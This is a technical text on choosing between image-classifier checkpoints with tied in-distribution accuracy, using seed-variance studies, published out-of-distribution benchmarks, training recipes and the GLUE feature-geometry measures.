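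A high R² doesn't rule out differences that matter between close candidates, because it measures the fit across all the models. Suppose the models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points. Ignoring the probit scale, an R² of 0.95 leaves residuals with a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or 3.4 points. Even an R² of 0.995 leaves 1.1 points. Miller and colleagues conjecture that models fall within one point of the curve on their best-behaved shifts, which would still allow two tied models to differ by up to two points.

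The residuals also limit how far one can trust a small lead. As a rough guide, suppose that each point of ID accuracy predicts one point of OOD accuracy and that the residuals are normally distributed and independent. If the lead is g points and the residuals have a standard deviation of r points, the leader is also better on the new data with probability Φ(g/(r√2)):

| Lead in ID accuracy | Residuals of 1 point | Residuals of 3 points |
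|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 points | 58% | 53% |
| 1 point | 76% | 59% |
| 3 points | 98% | 76% |

The two MobileNet V2 checkpoints in PyTorch differ by about 0.3 points in reported accuracy. Even if a large test showed that the lead was real, it would predict which checkpoint is more accurate on new data only slightly better than a coin toss. A three-point lead is worth following when the residuals are small.

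Actual residuals vary a lot with the shift. Taori and colleagues report that, among ImageNet models more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, the main positive outliers on photographs collected in a different way were trained on much more data, but their effective robustness was only about 1 to 2 points. One model trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the curve. On the video tests, a very large network trained on the same 300 million images reached 7.4 points. The Camelyon17 models with 95% ID accuracy differed by up to 45 points in OOD accuracy.

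A good residual on one shift is useful only if it carries over to the shift the model will face in use. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes how to measure this for language models by correlating scores on two shifted test sets after subtracting what in-domain performance predicts. Without the subtraction, any two test sets would look related because better models tend to do better on both. Wenzel and colleagues' result with a second shifted dataset suggests that residuals carry over to some extent, but they may not among runs of a single recipe.

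### Training runs that differ only in the random seed

The cleanest test of a tie is to train one architecture repeatedly with the same recipe, changing only the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues did this with 50 ResNet-50 networks. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all from one checkpoint pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives each group's average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest strength.

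| Test | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings and positions) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

The ResNet-50 runs' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ImageNet. If their accuracies on pixelated pictures follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 runs would typically be about 11 points apart. ID accuracy did not clearly correlate with accuracy on the corruptions. Accuracy on one corruption did not clearly correlate with accuracy on another either, so a run that handles pixelation well may have no advantage on motion blur. ID accuracy was a modest guide to ObjectNet accuracy for the BiT runs (rank correlation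 0.47) and a weaker, uncertain one for the ResNet-50 runs (0.22).

Small differences in ID accuracy between runs of the same training recipe are mostly luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 small networks on CIFAR-10 with one recipe and split the test set into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. From 1,000 runs of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Jordan estimated that true ID accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points. On ImageNet-Sketch, which uses drawings instead of photographs, the standard deviation was 0.257 points. Jordan estimated that a group of 50 runs will contain, on average, one pair whose true accuracies on the drawings differ by more than a point. Choosing the run with the highest ID accuracy would thus mean choosing by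 noise in the ID test, even though the runs can truly differ on the shifted data.

Unstable training is an exception. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the true ID accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points across runs. Some runs were bad, and an ID test could identify them.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medicine. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. AUC varied more across the ten copies on the new camera than on the standard test set (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007), and the significance test accounted for the new camera's smaller number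 of images (287 against 3,712). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that referred patients using a fixed confidence threshold could therefore have quite different referral rates depending on which of the two it used.

The most extreme spread comes from language models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the last layer. Their MNLI accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same answer for 93.1% of the pairs.

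McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This often works on MNLI but fails when the subject and object are swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%. Across all pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, it ranged from 5% to 55%.

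Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so even the best copies had learned only a little of the grammar the test requires. The experiment shows how much ID accuracy can miss, but even the best of the 100 copies would not have been a reliable model. HANS is also an unusually hard case for using ID accuracy as a guide, because its designers chose sentences on which a known shortcut fails.

The better and worse copies seem to be different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on the same 100 copies, which found that copies that succeeded on the word-overlap pairs and copies that relied on the shortcut lay in separate basins of the loss landscape. The height of this landscape is the training error at each setting of the weights, so two equally deep basins give the same error, and chance can decide which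 one a run ends up in.

### When the more accurate checkpoint does worse

Higher ID accuracy can also predict lower OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this effect by combining wrong training labels with features irrelevant to the task. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading cue to the class, and they corrupted labels with 50% probability. Among the networks that had memorised the training set, including the wrong labels, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

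The negative correlation required both memorisation and wrong labels. With clean labels, the correlation was positive despite the misleading cue. It was also positive, though weaker, when early stopping, smaller networks or stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage complex solutions) prevented the networks from memorising everything. In a version of the experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the correlation was also positive at low rates of label noise and negative at high rates.

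The explanation is that the useful features of a mislabelled picture point to the wrong answer for training purposes, so the network has to use incidental details to fit it. A shift can then alter those details. Sanyal and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier that uses k irrelevant features, each with a weight between τ and M in size. Suppose the shift pushes against these weights with average strength γ and varies with standard deviation σ in each feature. It then lowers the score of a correctly classified example by at least kτγ on average. If the original score was at most C, and C is smaller than kτγ, the probability that the classifier now gets the example wrong is at least

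1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

All else being equal, this approaches 1 as k grows. In their simulations, more training data raised ID accuracy. When the labels were noisy, it also made the classifier use more irrelevant features, which lowered OOD accuracy.

This seems to conflict with Wenzel and colleagues, who saw no decreasing trend in 172 pairs, but they used existing datasets and added no label noise. A 50% chance of corruption is very high, so the reversal is probably rare among checkpoints trained on carefully labelled data. The reversal deserves more thought when the labels were collected automatically from the web and the developer reports near-perfect training accuracy.

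Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found another reversal in heavily pruned models, produced by methods that search for a good subnetwork among a network's initial weights. On CIFAR-10, the pruned models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under Gaussian noise. The average slope was −1.16 on the probit scale, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.47). Compressed checkpoints for phones may therefore need a separate test on noisy images.

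A misleading cue, such as surgical ink in skin photographs, can cause the same problem without any label noise. Suppose the ink matches the diagnosis in 95% of a clinic's photographs, and a checkpoint that doesn't use the ink is right 90% of the time. Someone following the accuracy rule would discard this checkpoint and choose one that relies only on the ink, even though that one will miss every cancer in unmarked photographs.

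### Newer models and other kinds of data

Most of this evidence comes from models published before 2025, but some newer results are consistent with it. *CNS-Bench* examined whether larger models handle shifts better because of their size or because of their higher ID accuracy. In DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, the larger models lost less accuracy under shift. After controlling for ID accuracy, however, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358. The larger models' advantage thus came with their higher ID accuracy, which is consistent with accuracy on the line.

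Models that never trained on the chooser's original dataset may follow a different line. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet models, without fine-tuning, on CIFAR-10 and on newer test sets collected in nearly the same way. These models lost less accuracy on the newer sets than models trained on CIFAR-10, and they formed their own line. Two versions of CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, fell slightly above the ordinary line. Fine-tuned models usually fell on or near the ordinary line, but on the wildlife photographs they followed a different one, which also depended on a setting of the fine-tuning. Comparing by ID accuracy alone is therefore risky when one checkpoint is fine-tuned and the other is used as downloaded.

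ID accuracy can be irrelevant when new data is very far from the training data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses foundation models for tables of data, which make predictions for a new table without further training. It proves that, under its assumptions, the predictions tend towards one constant answer as the inputs move far from the training data. OOD accuracy then equals the share of new cases for which that answer is correct. For example, if a model predicts income from census data, always answering "low" for women can be more accurate than the model was on its original data, because fewer of the women have high incomes. The result describes a limit, so it doesn't establish how far real deployment data must move before it applies.

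Such a model would look robust by accuracy even though it had stopped distinguishing between cases. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which also studies tables, therefore compares models by macro F1 as well as accuracy. The F1 score for a class combines the share of cases in that class that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores across classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Someone whose deployment data have a different mix of classes can compute both measures from the saved predictions and see whether the leading checkpoint ranks first because of the most common class.

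## Using the training record and published robustness results

When checkpoints tie on ID accuracy, the chooser can still look up how the developer trained each one and whether anyone has published its results on shifted data. Published results for the exact same weights are better evidence than the training recipe, because a recipe combines many ingredients, and one that helps on one kind of shifted data can have no effect on another, or do harm.

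### The public test sets

Most of the published evidence on image classifiers comes from six test sets built around ImageNet's classes.

| Test set | Pictures | ImageNet classes covered | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, collected about ten years later in nearly the same way |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Natural photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong |
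| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 | 1,000 | Drawings, mostly in black and white |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000, each in 95 versions | 1,000 | 19 artificial corruptions at five strengths |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 | Household objects in unusual positions and settings |

ImageNet-V2 is the least useful benchmark for breaking a tie, because in-distribution accuracy already predicts ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly. The most useful of the others is the one whose images most resemble the deployment data. For a grainy camera, the noise scores within ImageNet-C are more useful than the average over all 19 corruptions, which can hide a bad result on one of them.

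### Pretraining data

The training record is usually in the developer's paper or model card, and timm includes part of it in the checkpoint's name. Hugging Face's *Changelog* for timm lists two checkpoints of one MobileNetV4 network, with names ending in `e600_r384_in1k` and `e230_r384_in12k_ft_in1k`. The first was trained only on ImageNet-1K, while the second was trained on ImageNet-12K, a larger collection with roughly 12,000 classes, and then fine-tuned ("ft") on ImageNet-1K. On 480-pixel images, they score 83.82% and 84.77%, respectively.

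More varied pretraining data usually improves robustness to natural shifts and changes of style. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares ViT-B/16 checkpoints that were pretrained on different data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. In the table, AugReg combines augmentation (random changes to the training images) with regularisation. ImageNet-21K has about 21,000 classes, and LAION-2B has about two billion captioned images from the web.

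| First training data | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | A | Sketch | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, with AugReg | 79.2 | 66.4 | 25.7 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-21K, with AugReg | 84.5 | 74.0 | 39.1 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pictures | 85.3 | 75.7 | 50.7 | 47.3 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 62.6 |
| LAION-2B | 85.5 | 75.6 | 42.3 | 41.5 | 55.4 | 68.8 | 63.0 |

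Of two checkpoints trained with AugReg, the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K scores 5.3 points higher on ImageNet than the one pretrained on ImageNet-1K, but 28.2 points higher on ImageNet-A and 18.8 points higher on ImageNet-R. This compares only one checkpoint per dataset, so other details of training may account for part of the gains.

The checkpoints in the last two rows differ by only 0.2 points on ImageNet. The OpenAI checkpoint is 8.4 points ahead on ObjectNet, while the LAION checkpoint is 4.5 points ahead on ImageNet-Sketch. Knowing that both were trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures would not have been enough to choose between them. The ImageNet-21K checkpoint does best on ImageNet-C, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to AugReg because it includes some of the same corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast.

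### Augmentation and adversarial training

Augmentation can change robustness a lot without changing ImageNet accuracy much. The figures below are from Gavrikov and Keuper's tests of ResNet-50 checkpoints. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of a picture, DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through a randomly perturbed image-processing network, and PixMix mixes in fractals and other patterns. The attack column shows accuracy under their adversarial attack, which changes pixels by at most 0.5/255.

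| Training | ImageNet | V2 | C | R | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.15 | 63.14 | 41.12 | 36.16 | 18.39 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.80 | 63.65 | 59.53 | 46.79 | 40.40 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.09 | 65.89 | 52.99 | 40.31 | 23.02 |
| Adversarial training, changes up to 1/255 | 72.04 | 59.21 | 38.82 | 40.96 | 66.39 |
| Adversarial training, changes up to 8/255 | 54.53 | 41.86 | 28.78 | 34.84 | 52.57 |

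The accuracy rule would choose the original checkpoint over the DeepAugment and AugMix one because the original scores a third of a point higher on ImageNet. But the original does 18.4 points worse on corrupted pictures and 10.6 points worse on renditions. The two are half a point apart on ImageNet-V2, so the augmentation gives little advantage on ordinary new photographs.

The type of augmentation the developer used also matters. OpticsAugment, which imitates the blur of imperfect lenses, raised ImageNet-C accuracy by only 1.8 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.9. A model card that lists only "strong augmentation" is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint is robust.

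Adversarial training has mixed effects outside attacks. The checkpoint trained with changes of up to 1/255 has the highest accuracy under attack of all 48, and it beats the original recipe on renditions by 4.8 points, but it does worse on corrupted pictures and new photographs. The checkpoint trained with changes of up to 8/255 does worse than the original recipe on every test in the table except the attack. Under attack it is still less accurate than the 1/255 checkpoint, because it classifies so few unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy drops only two points under attack, so ranking models by the size of the drop would make it look excellent.

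Checkpoints described as "self-supervised", meaning they learned their features without labels, also differ in robustness. On ImageNet-R, the DINO and SwAV checkpoints of ResNet-50 score about six points below the original recipe, while MoCo V3 scores 0.9 points above it after 1,000 epochs of training.

### Losses, label smoothing and distillation

The loss is the quantity that training minimises. The standard loss for classifiers is softmax cross-entropy, which turns the class scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the right class. With K classes, label smoothing of strength α changes the right class's target from 1 to 1 − α + α/K and every other class's target from 0 to α/K. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, α = 0.1 gives targets of 0.9001 and 0.0001.

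Losses that raise ImageNet accuracy can make a checkpoint's features worse for new classes. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each of nine losses, then fitted linear probes on eight other datasets. The losses included sigmoid cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and cosine softmax, which scores a class only by the angle between the feature vector and the class's weights.

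| Loss | ImageNet | Food | CIFAR-100 | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| With label smoothing | 77.6 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 73.4 | 75.7 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 36.7 | 91.1 |

Cosine softmax gained 0.9 points on ImageNet but lost 23.6 on car models. Kornblith and colleagues found that the loss functions with higher ImageNet accuracy pulled pictures of the same class closer together in feature space. This makes ImageNet's own classes easier to separate but discards differences within a class, such as those between two makes of sports car. The pets dataset is less affected, probably because its classes are cat and dog breeds, and ImageNet already has more than a hundred dog breeds.

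These results come from transferring frozen features to new classes, so they don't show that a label-smoothed checkpoint performs worse in fog or with a new camera. The differences also mostly disappeared when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network.

The training loss still matters when choosing between some well-known checkpoints. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) describes timm's modern ResNet-50 recipes, A1, A2 and A3. All three use binary cross-entropy (also called the sigmoid loss), and A1 adds label smoothing. A1 reaches 80.4% on ImageNet, while PyTorch's old checkpoint, trained with softmax cross-entropy, reaches 76.1%. A textile mill training a linear probe on pictures of weaving faults can't assume that A1's lead will carry over, and should probe both. The recipes differ in many other ways too, so the older checkpoint may not be better either.

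The effect of distillation, in which a network learns to copy another model's outputs, on robustness is harder to assess. Noisy Student, a large network trained on a teacher's labels, is one of the rare ImageNet models with positive effective robustness, meaning OOD accuracy above what its ID accuracy predicts. But it also trained on 300 million extra images, so the teacher's labels may not be the cause. On this evidence, knowing that a checkpoint was distilled is no reason to prefer or avoid it.

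### What later fine-tuning can remove

A checkpoint may have lost some of the robustness it gained from pretraining during later fine-tuning. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Google fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet and measured their effective robustness after every epoch. Effective robustness rose at first, peaked partway through, and then declined. By the end, it was gone on ImageNet-V2, but the same network kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights never had a significant amount.

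The pattern held across several architectures and learning rates, whether Andreassen and colleagues trained the whole network or only its last layer. The peak in effective robustness was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining datasets. The researchers tried several ways of keeping effective robustness at high in-distribution accuracy, and none worked.

Both ID and OOD accuracy kept rising during fine-tuning, so the fall in effective robustness is not a reason to prefer a half-finished checkpoint. Effective robustness fell because the model's lead in OOD accuracy over ordinary models with the same ID accuracy shrank. A pretrained model with an impressive robustness result may therefore no longer be more robust than those models once somebody has fine-tuned it to high accuracy on ImageNet.

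OOD accuracy itself can collapse after fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint for ten epochs on one of eight shifted versions of ImageNet and tested it on the other seven, repeating this for each version. The table combines their starting accuracies with the average changes they report.

| Starting checkpoint (ViT-B/16) | Before | After full fine-tuning | After linear probing |
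|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, with AugReg | 41.8 | 43.1 | 42.5 |
| ImageNet-21K, with AugReg | 56.6 | 51.1 | 56.3 |
| LAION-2B | 60.4 | 22.3 | 58.4 |

The ImageNet-21K and LAION-2B checkpoints start within four points of each other and end 29 points apart. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-R even improved the ImageNet-21K checkpoint's performance on ImageNet-Sketch. After full fine-tuning, the LAION-2B checkpoint is also far behind the one pretrained only on ImageNet-1K. With a linear probe, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged, the LAION-2B checkpoint stays ahead of the other two.

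Hwang and colleagues link the collapse to pretraining on a very large dataset and then fine-tuning on a small one. They found it after pretraining on a 400-million-picture version of LAION but not on a 100-million-picture version. However, they fine-tuned every checkpoint with the same learning rate, so the collapse may partly reflect a rate that was too high for the web-trained ones. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, a method called WiSE-FT, reduced the LAION-2B checkpoint's average loss from 38.1 points to 21.6.

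In a milder case from Gavrikov and Keuper's results, a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised pictures scores 91.0% on Stylized ImageNet and 46.9% on ImageNet-C. A further round of fine-tuning raises its ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points but lowers those scores to 45.0% and 43.6%.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce adversarial robustness, because it rewards correct answers on unaltered images and doesn't penalise changes that make the network easier to attack. Hubs often host chains of models, each fine-tuned from the one before, and a robustness score reported for the first model applies only to the weights that were tested. Anyone who needs that robustness should rerun the attack on the checkpoint they plan to use.

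### timm's result files and RobustBench

For image classifiers, timm's result files are the best place to start. According to Hugging Face's *Results*, they give ImageNet and out-of-distribution (OOD) results for every timm model with pretrained weights. The maintainers last reported an update on 31 October 2025, when they checked the results with several versions of PyTorch and timm.

*Validation and Benchmark Results*, the guide to these files, lists five tests besides the standard one: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-ReaL, which keeps the original validation pictures but corrects their labels. The list doesn't include ImageNet-C or ObjectNet. Each file gives a model's accuracy, its rank, and the difference from its accuracy on ordinary pictures. According to the guide, timm's developers selected models on the ImageNet validation set, so those accuracies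 don't come from a true test set.

One can filter the files to a single architecture, keep the checkpoints within the margin for a tie, and sort them by their scores on the most relevant shifted set. The rows should have the same image size, because size affects accuracy. One timm checkpoint of ResNet-50-D, a variant of ResNet-50, scores 80.95% on ImageNet with 224-pixel images and 81.84% with 288-pixel images. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between the checkpoints being compared.

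RobustBench is a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness with downloadable models. It ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, so their scores are comparable. In its main ImageNet ranking, attacks can change each pixel by up to 4/255, eight times the limit in Gavrikov and Keuper's test, so scores from the two can't be compared.

An adversarial score is not a reliable measure of general robustness, because most of Gavrikov and Keuper's other benchmarks did not correlate with it. RobustBench ranks models separately on corrupted images, and those rankings are more relevant to someone concerned about weather or sensor noise.

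### Six ResNet-50 checkpoints within half a point

Six of timm's ResNet-50 checkpoints, with ImageNet accuracies between 79.76% and 80.10%, are a good example. Gavrikov and Keuper's results for them include ImageNet-C, which is missing from timm's files. The number in brackets is the rank among the six.

| Checkpoint | ImageNet | V2 | A | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80.10 | 68.73 (2) | 11.03 (3) | 50.93 (3) | 40.60 (5) |
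| A1H | 80.10 | 68.47 (5) | 15.21 (1) | 49.36 (5) | 40.99 (2) |
| C2 | 79.92 | 68.80 (1) | 11.49 (2) | 51.62 (1) | 40.73 (3) |
| D | 79.89 | 68.73 (2) | 9.76 (5) | 51.26 (2) | 40.61 (4) |
| A2 | 79.80 | 67.29 (6) | 7.36 (6) | 48.98 (6) | 38.39 (6) |
| C1 | 79.76 | 68.54 (4) | 10.07 (4) | 50.60 (4) | 41.54 (1) |

The ranking changes with the test set. A1H is first on hard photographs and fifth on corrupted pictures. C1, which has the lowest ImageNet accuracy, is first on renditions and on ImageNet-Sketch, where it scores 30.29%.

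Not all of these differences are meaningful. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 pictures, so if two checkpoints differ in correctness on 15% of them, the standard error of the gap is √1,500 / 10,000, or 0.39 points. The top five are within 0.33 points of one another, less than one standard error, so they are tied. On ImageNet-A, A1H's lead of 3.7 points over C2 is more than six standard errors, even if the two checkpoints never classified the same picture correctly. C1's lead of 0.55 points over A1H on ImageNet-R is borderline.

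The firmest conclusion is that A2 is a poor choice. It is last on all four sets and on ImageNet-Sketch, although it is only 0.3 points behind the leaders on ImageNet. This is probably not due to one unlucky training run. Wightman and colleagues trained the A2 recipe with 100 random seeds and got an average of 67.99% on ImageNet-V2. The run they kept as their main A2 weights scored 67.90% with their own preprocessing, so it is typical of the recipe.

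As in Jordan's experiments, small differences in accuracy among those 100 runs meant little. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.10 points on ImageNet and 0.23 on ImageNet-V2. Chance alone would produce about that much variation on test sets of these sizes if, for any two runs, one was right and the other wrong on 10% of the pictures.

The choice among the remaining five depends on the deployment data. C2 is in the top three everywhere and suits someone who expects noise and blur. A1H has the highest average over the four shifted sets, 43.5% against 43.2% for C2, but only because of its large lead on ImageNet-A.

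Preprocessing could still change the order of checkpoints with close scores. Gavrikov and Keuper used the same resizing and cropping for every checkpoint, while Wightman and colleagues recommend a wider crop for their recipes. In their paper, A2 trails A1 by 0.8 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with 1.4 points in Gavrikov and Keuper's results.

### Where published scores mislead

Some test sets cover only part of ImageNet. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have 200 classes each, and evaluators normally let the model choose only among those, which is easier than choosing among 1,000. If a checkpoint scores 76% on ImageNet, 90% on ordinary pictures of the 200 ImageNet-R classes, and 36% on ImageNet-R, the shift has lowered its accuracy by 54 points, but comparing against the full ImageNet score would give a drop of only 40. timm therefore provides separate files with accuracies on ordinary pictures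 of the same 200 classes. The subset matters less when comparing two checkpoints on the same test, unless it leaves out the classes the checkpoint will be used for.

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The original ResNet-50 checkpoint scores 0.03% on it, while another ResNet-50 with ordinary training and slightly lower ImageNet accuracy scores 1.85%. The second checkpoint probably scores higher because its mistakes differ somewhat from those of the model used to select the photographs, not because it is more robust.

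ImageNet-C scores come in more than one form. The original protocol divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early network, and averages the ratios, so lower is better. Gavrikov and Keuper report plain accuracy, where higher is better. They also note that some researchers resize and crop the images again, although they are already the right size. This removes detail and means the results can't be compared with others.

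A high score may mean only that the test resembles the training data. Training on stylised pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy on Stylized ImageNet from 37.1% to 91.0%, but on ImageNet-V2 the checkpoint was 0.7 points worse than the original. A model pretrained on billions of web pictures may have already seen some of the test pictures or near copies of them. Test sets can also overlap with each other. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share some images, as Hwang and colleagues point out, so good results on both are not independent evidence.

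Published accuracies can also be based on fewer pictures than the name of the test suggests. For A1, Gavrikov and Keuper report 88.65% on ImageNet-ReaL, while Wightman and colleagues report 85.7%. All the ImageNet-ReaL accuracies in Gavrikov and Keuper's table are whole multiples of 1/326, which suggests that they used only 326 pictures instead of about 50,000. Their Stylized ImageNet accuracies also fit a total of 800 pictures. With 800 pictures, the standard error of a score near 38% is 1.7 points, and the difference between A1H (39.00%) and A2 (38.38%) amounts to only five pictures.

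## Measuring the shape of each class in the model's features

Many checkpoints have no published robustness results, and their training records are too vague to choose by. Their features may help with the choice instead. Each picture's feature vector is a point, so the pictures of one class form a cloud of points. Two checkpoints with the same accuracy can arrange these clouds quite differently.

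Chou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) turn this into a rule for choosing between several sets of weights for one architecture when the goal is transfer to new classes. They prefer the checkpoint with the higher effective dimension, D_eff, and the higher effective utility, Ψ_eff, both measured only on the checkpoint's original data.

### How many dimensions the classes need

The method is based on how many dimensions can be removed before a linear classifier stops working. Suppose there are P classes, each with a label y of +1 or −1, and each feature vector has N numbers. The method represents each class by its convex hull, which contains the class's points and everything between them. It then projects all the hulls onto a random space of N′ dimensions. The projection preserves separability if a flat boundary through the origin can still separate the positive classes from the negative ones.

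Well-separated classes survive even when N′ is small, while barely separated ones start to overlap almost at once. The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest N′ at which the classes stay separable at least half the time. Three measures of the clouds determine it:

N_crit = P · D_eff / (Ψ_eff (1 + R_eff⁻²))

- D_eff, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies, counting only variation that matters for separating the classes. It falls when different classes vary along the same directions.
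- R_eff, the effective radius, is the size of that variation relative to the distance of the class's centre from the origin.
- Ψ_eff, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1. It falls when the clouds shrink without becoming any easier to separate.

For two classes with D_eff = 10, R_eff = 1 and Ψ_eff = 0.9, N_crit is 20 / (0.9 × 2), or about 11. Halving the radius lowers it to about 4, and halving the dimension instead lowers it to about 6, so the original task is easier when the clouds are smaller or have fewer dimensions.

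The theory comes from neuroscience and statistical physics. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), early versions assumed infinitely many neurons and classes, assumptions that often don't hold for real data. Chou and colleagues use a version called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), which works from the measured feature vectors without those assumptions.

### Anchor points

Nobody has to perform the random projections, because N_crit can be calculated more directly. Multiply every feature vector by its class's label, and consider all the weighted sums of the results,

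v = Σ y^μ λ_i^μ z_i^μ

where z_i^μ is the feature vector of picture i in class μ and no weight λ is negative. These sums fill a cone. A projection ruins separability when it squashes some nonzero sum in the cone to zero, and this is more likely when the cone is wide.

To measure the width, one draws a random vector t with independent standard normal entries and finds the v that points most nearly along t. Averaging over many draws of t and y gives

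N_crit = E[ max (⟨t, v⟩ / ‖v‖)² ]

where the maximum is over the weights λ, and a standard quadratic-programming solver can find it. The solution also shows which pictures matter. For each class, the weighted average

s^μ = Σ_i λ_i^μ z_i^μ / Σ_i λ_i^μ

is the class's anchor point for that draw. Anchor points resemble the support vectors of a support-vector machine, the few training examples that fix the position of its boundary. The difference is that GLUE averages over many random draws, while a support-vector machine finds one best boundary.

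The next step splits each anchor point into its average over all draws, s₀, and its deviation from that average in the current draw, s₁. Let S, S₀ and S₁ be matrices with one row per class, holding the anchor points, their averages and their deviations, each multiplied by the class's label. With † for the pseudoinverse, which extends the matrix inverse to matrices that have none, three quantities follow:

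a = (S t)ᵀ (S Sᵀ)† (S t)

b = (S₁ t)ᵀ (S₁ S₁ᵀ)† (S₁ t)

c = (S₁ t)ᵀ (S₀ S₀ᵀ + S₁ S₁ᵀ)† (S₁ t)

Here a is the squared length of the part of t that lies in the space spanned by the anchor points, and b is the same for the deviations alone. The extra term in c makes it smaller than b when the class centres are large compared with the deviations. The three measures are

D_eff = E[b] / P

R_eff = √( E[c] / (E[b] − E[c]) )

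Ψ_eff = E[c] / E[a]

It follows that 1 + R_eff⁻² equals E[b] / E[c]. Substituting this into the formula for N_crit cancels E[b] and E[c] and leaves E[a], which is N_crit. The formula is therefore an identity, not a fit to data. It implies nothing about new classes, so only experiments can establish the link to transfer.

### From features to a verdict

For pretrained ImageNet checkpoints, Chou and colleagues proceed as follows:

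1. Run each checkpoint on the ImageNet validation pictures and save the output of the penultimate layer. For a network with 2,048 features, this takes about 400 megabytes.
2. Pick two classes at random and take 50 feature vectors from each. The validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so this uses all of them.
3. Apply a preprocessing step called Gaussianization, which ensures that the two clouds are linearly separable to begin with.
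4. Compute D_eff, R_eff and Ψ_eff for the pair.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times, then take the mean and standard error of each measure.
6. Predict that checkpoint A will transfer better than B if A's D_eff is higher by more than the two standard errors added together, and its Ψ_eff is too. Otherwise, give no verdict.

R_eff plays no part in the verdict, and neither does the checkpoint's accuracy.

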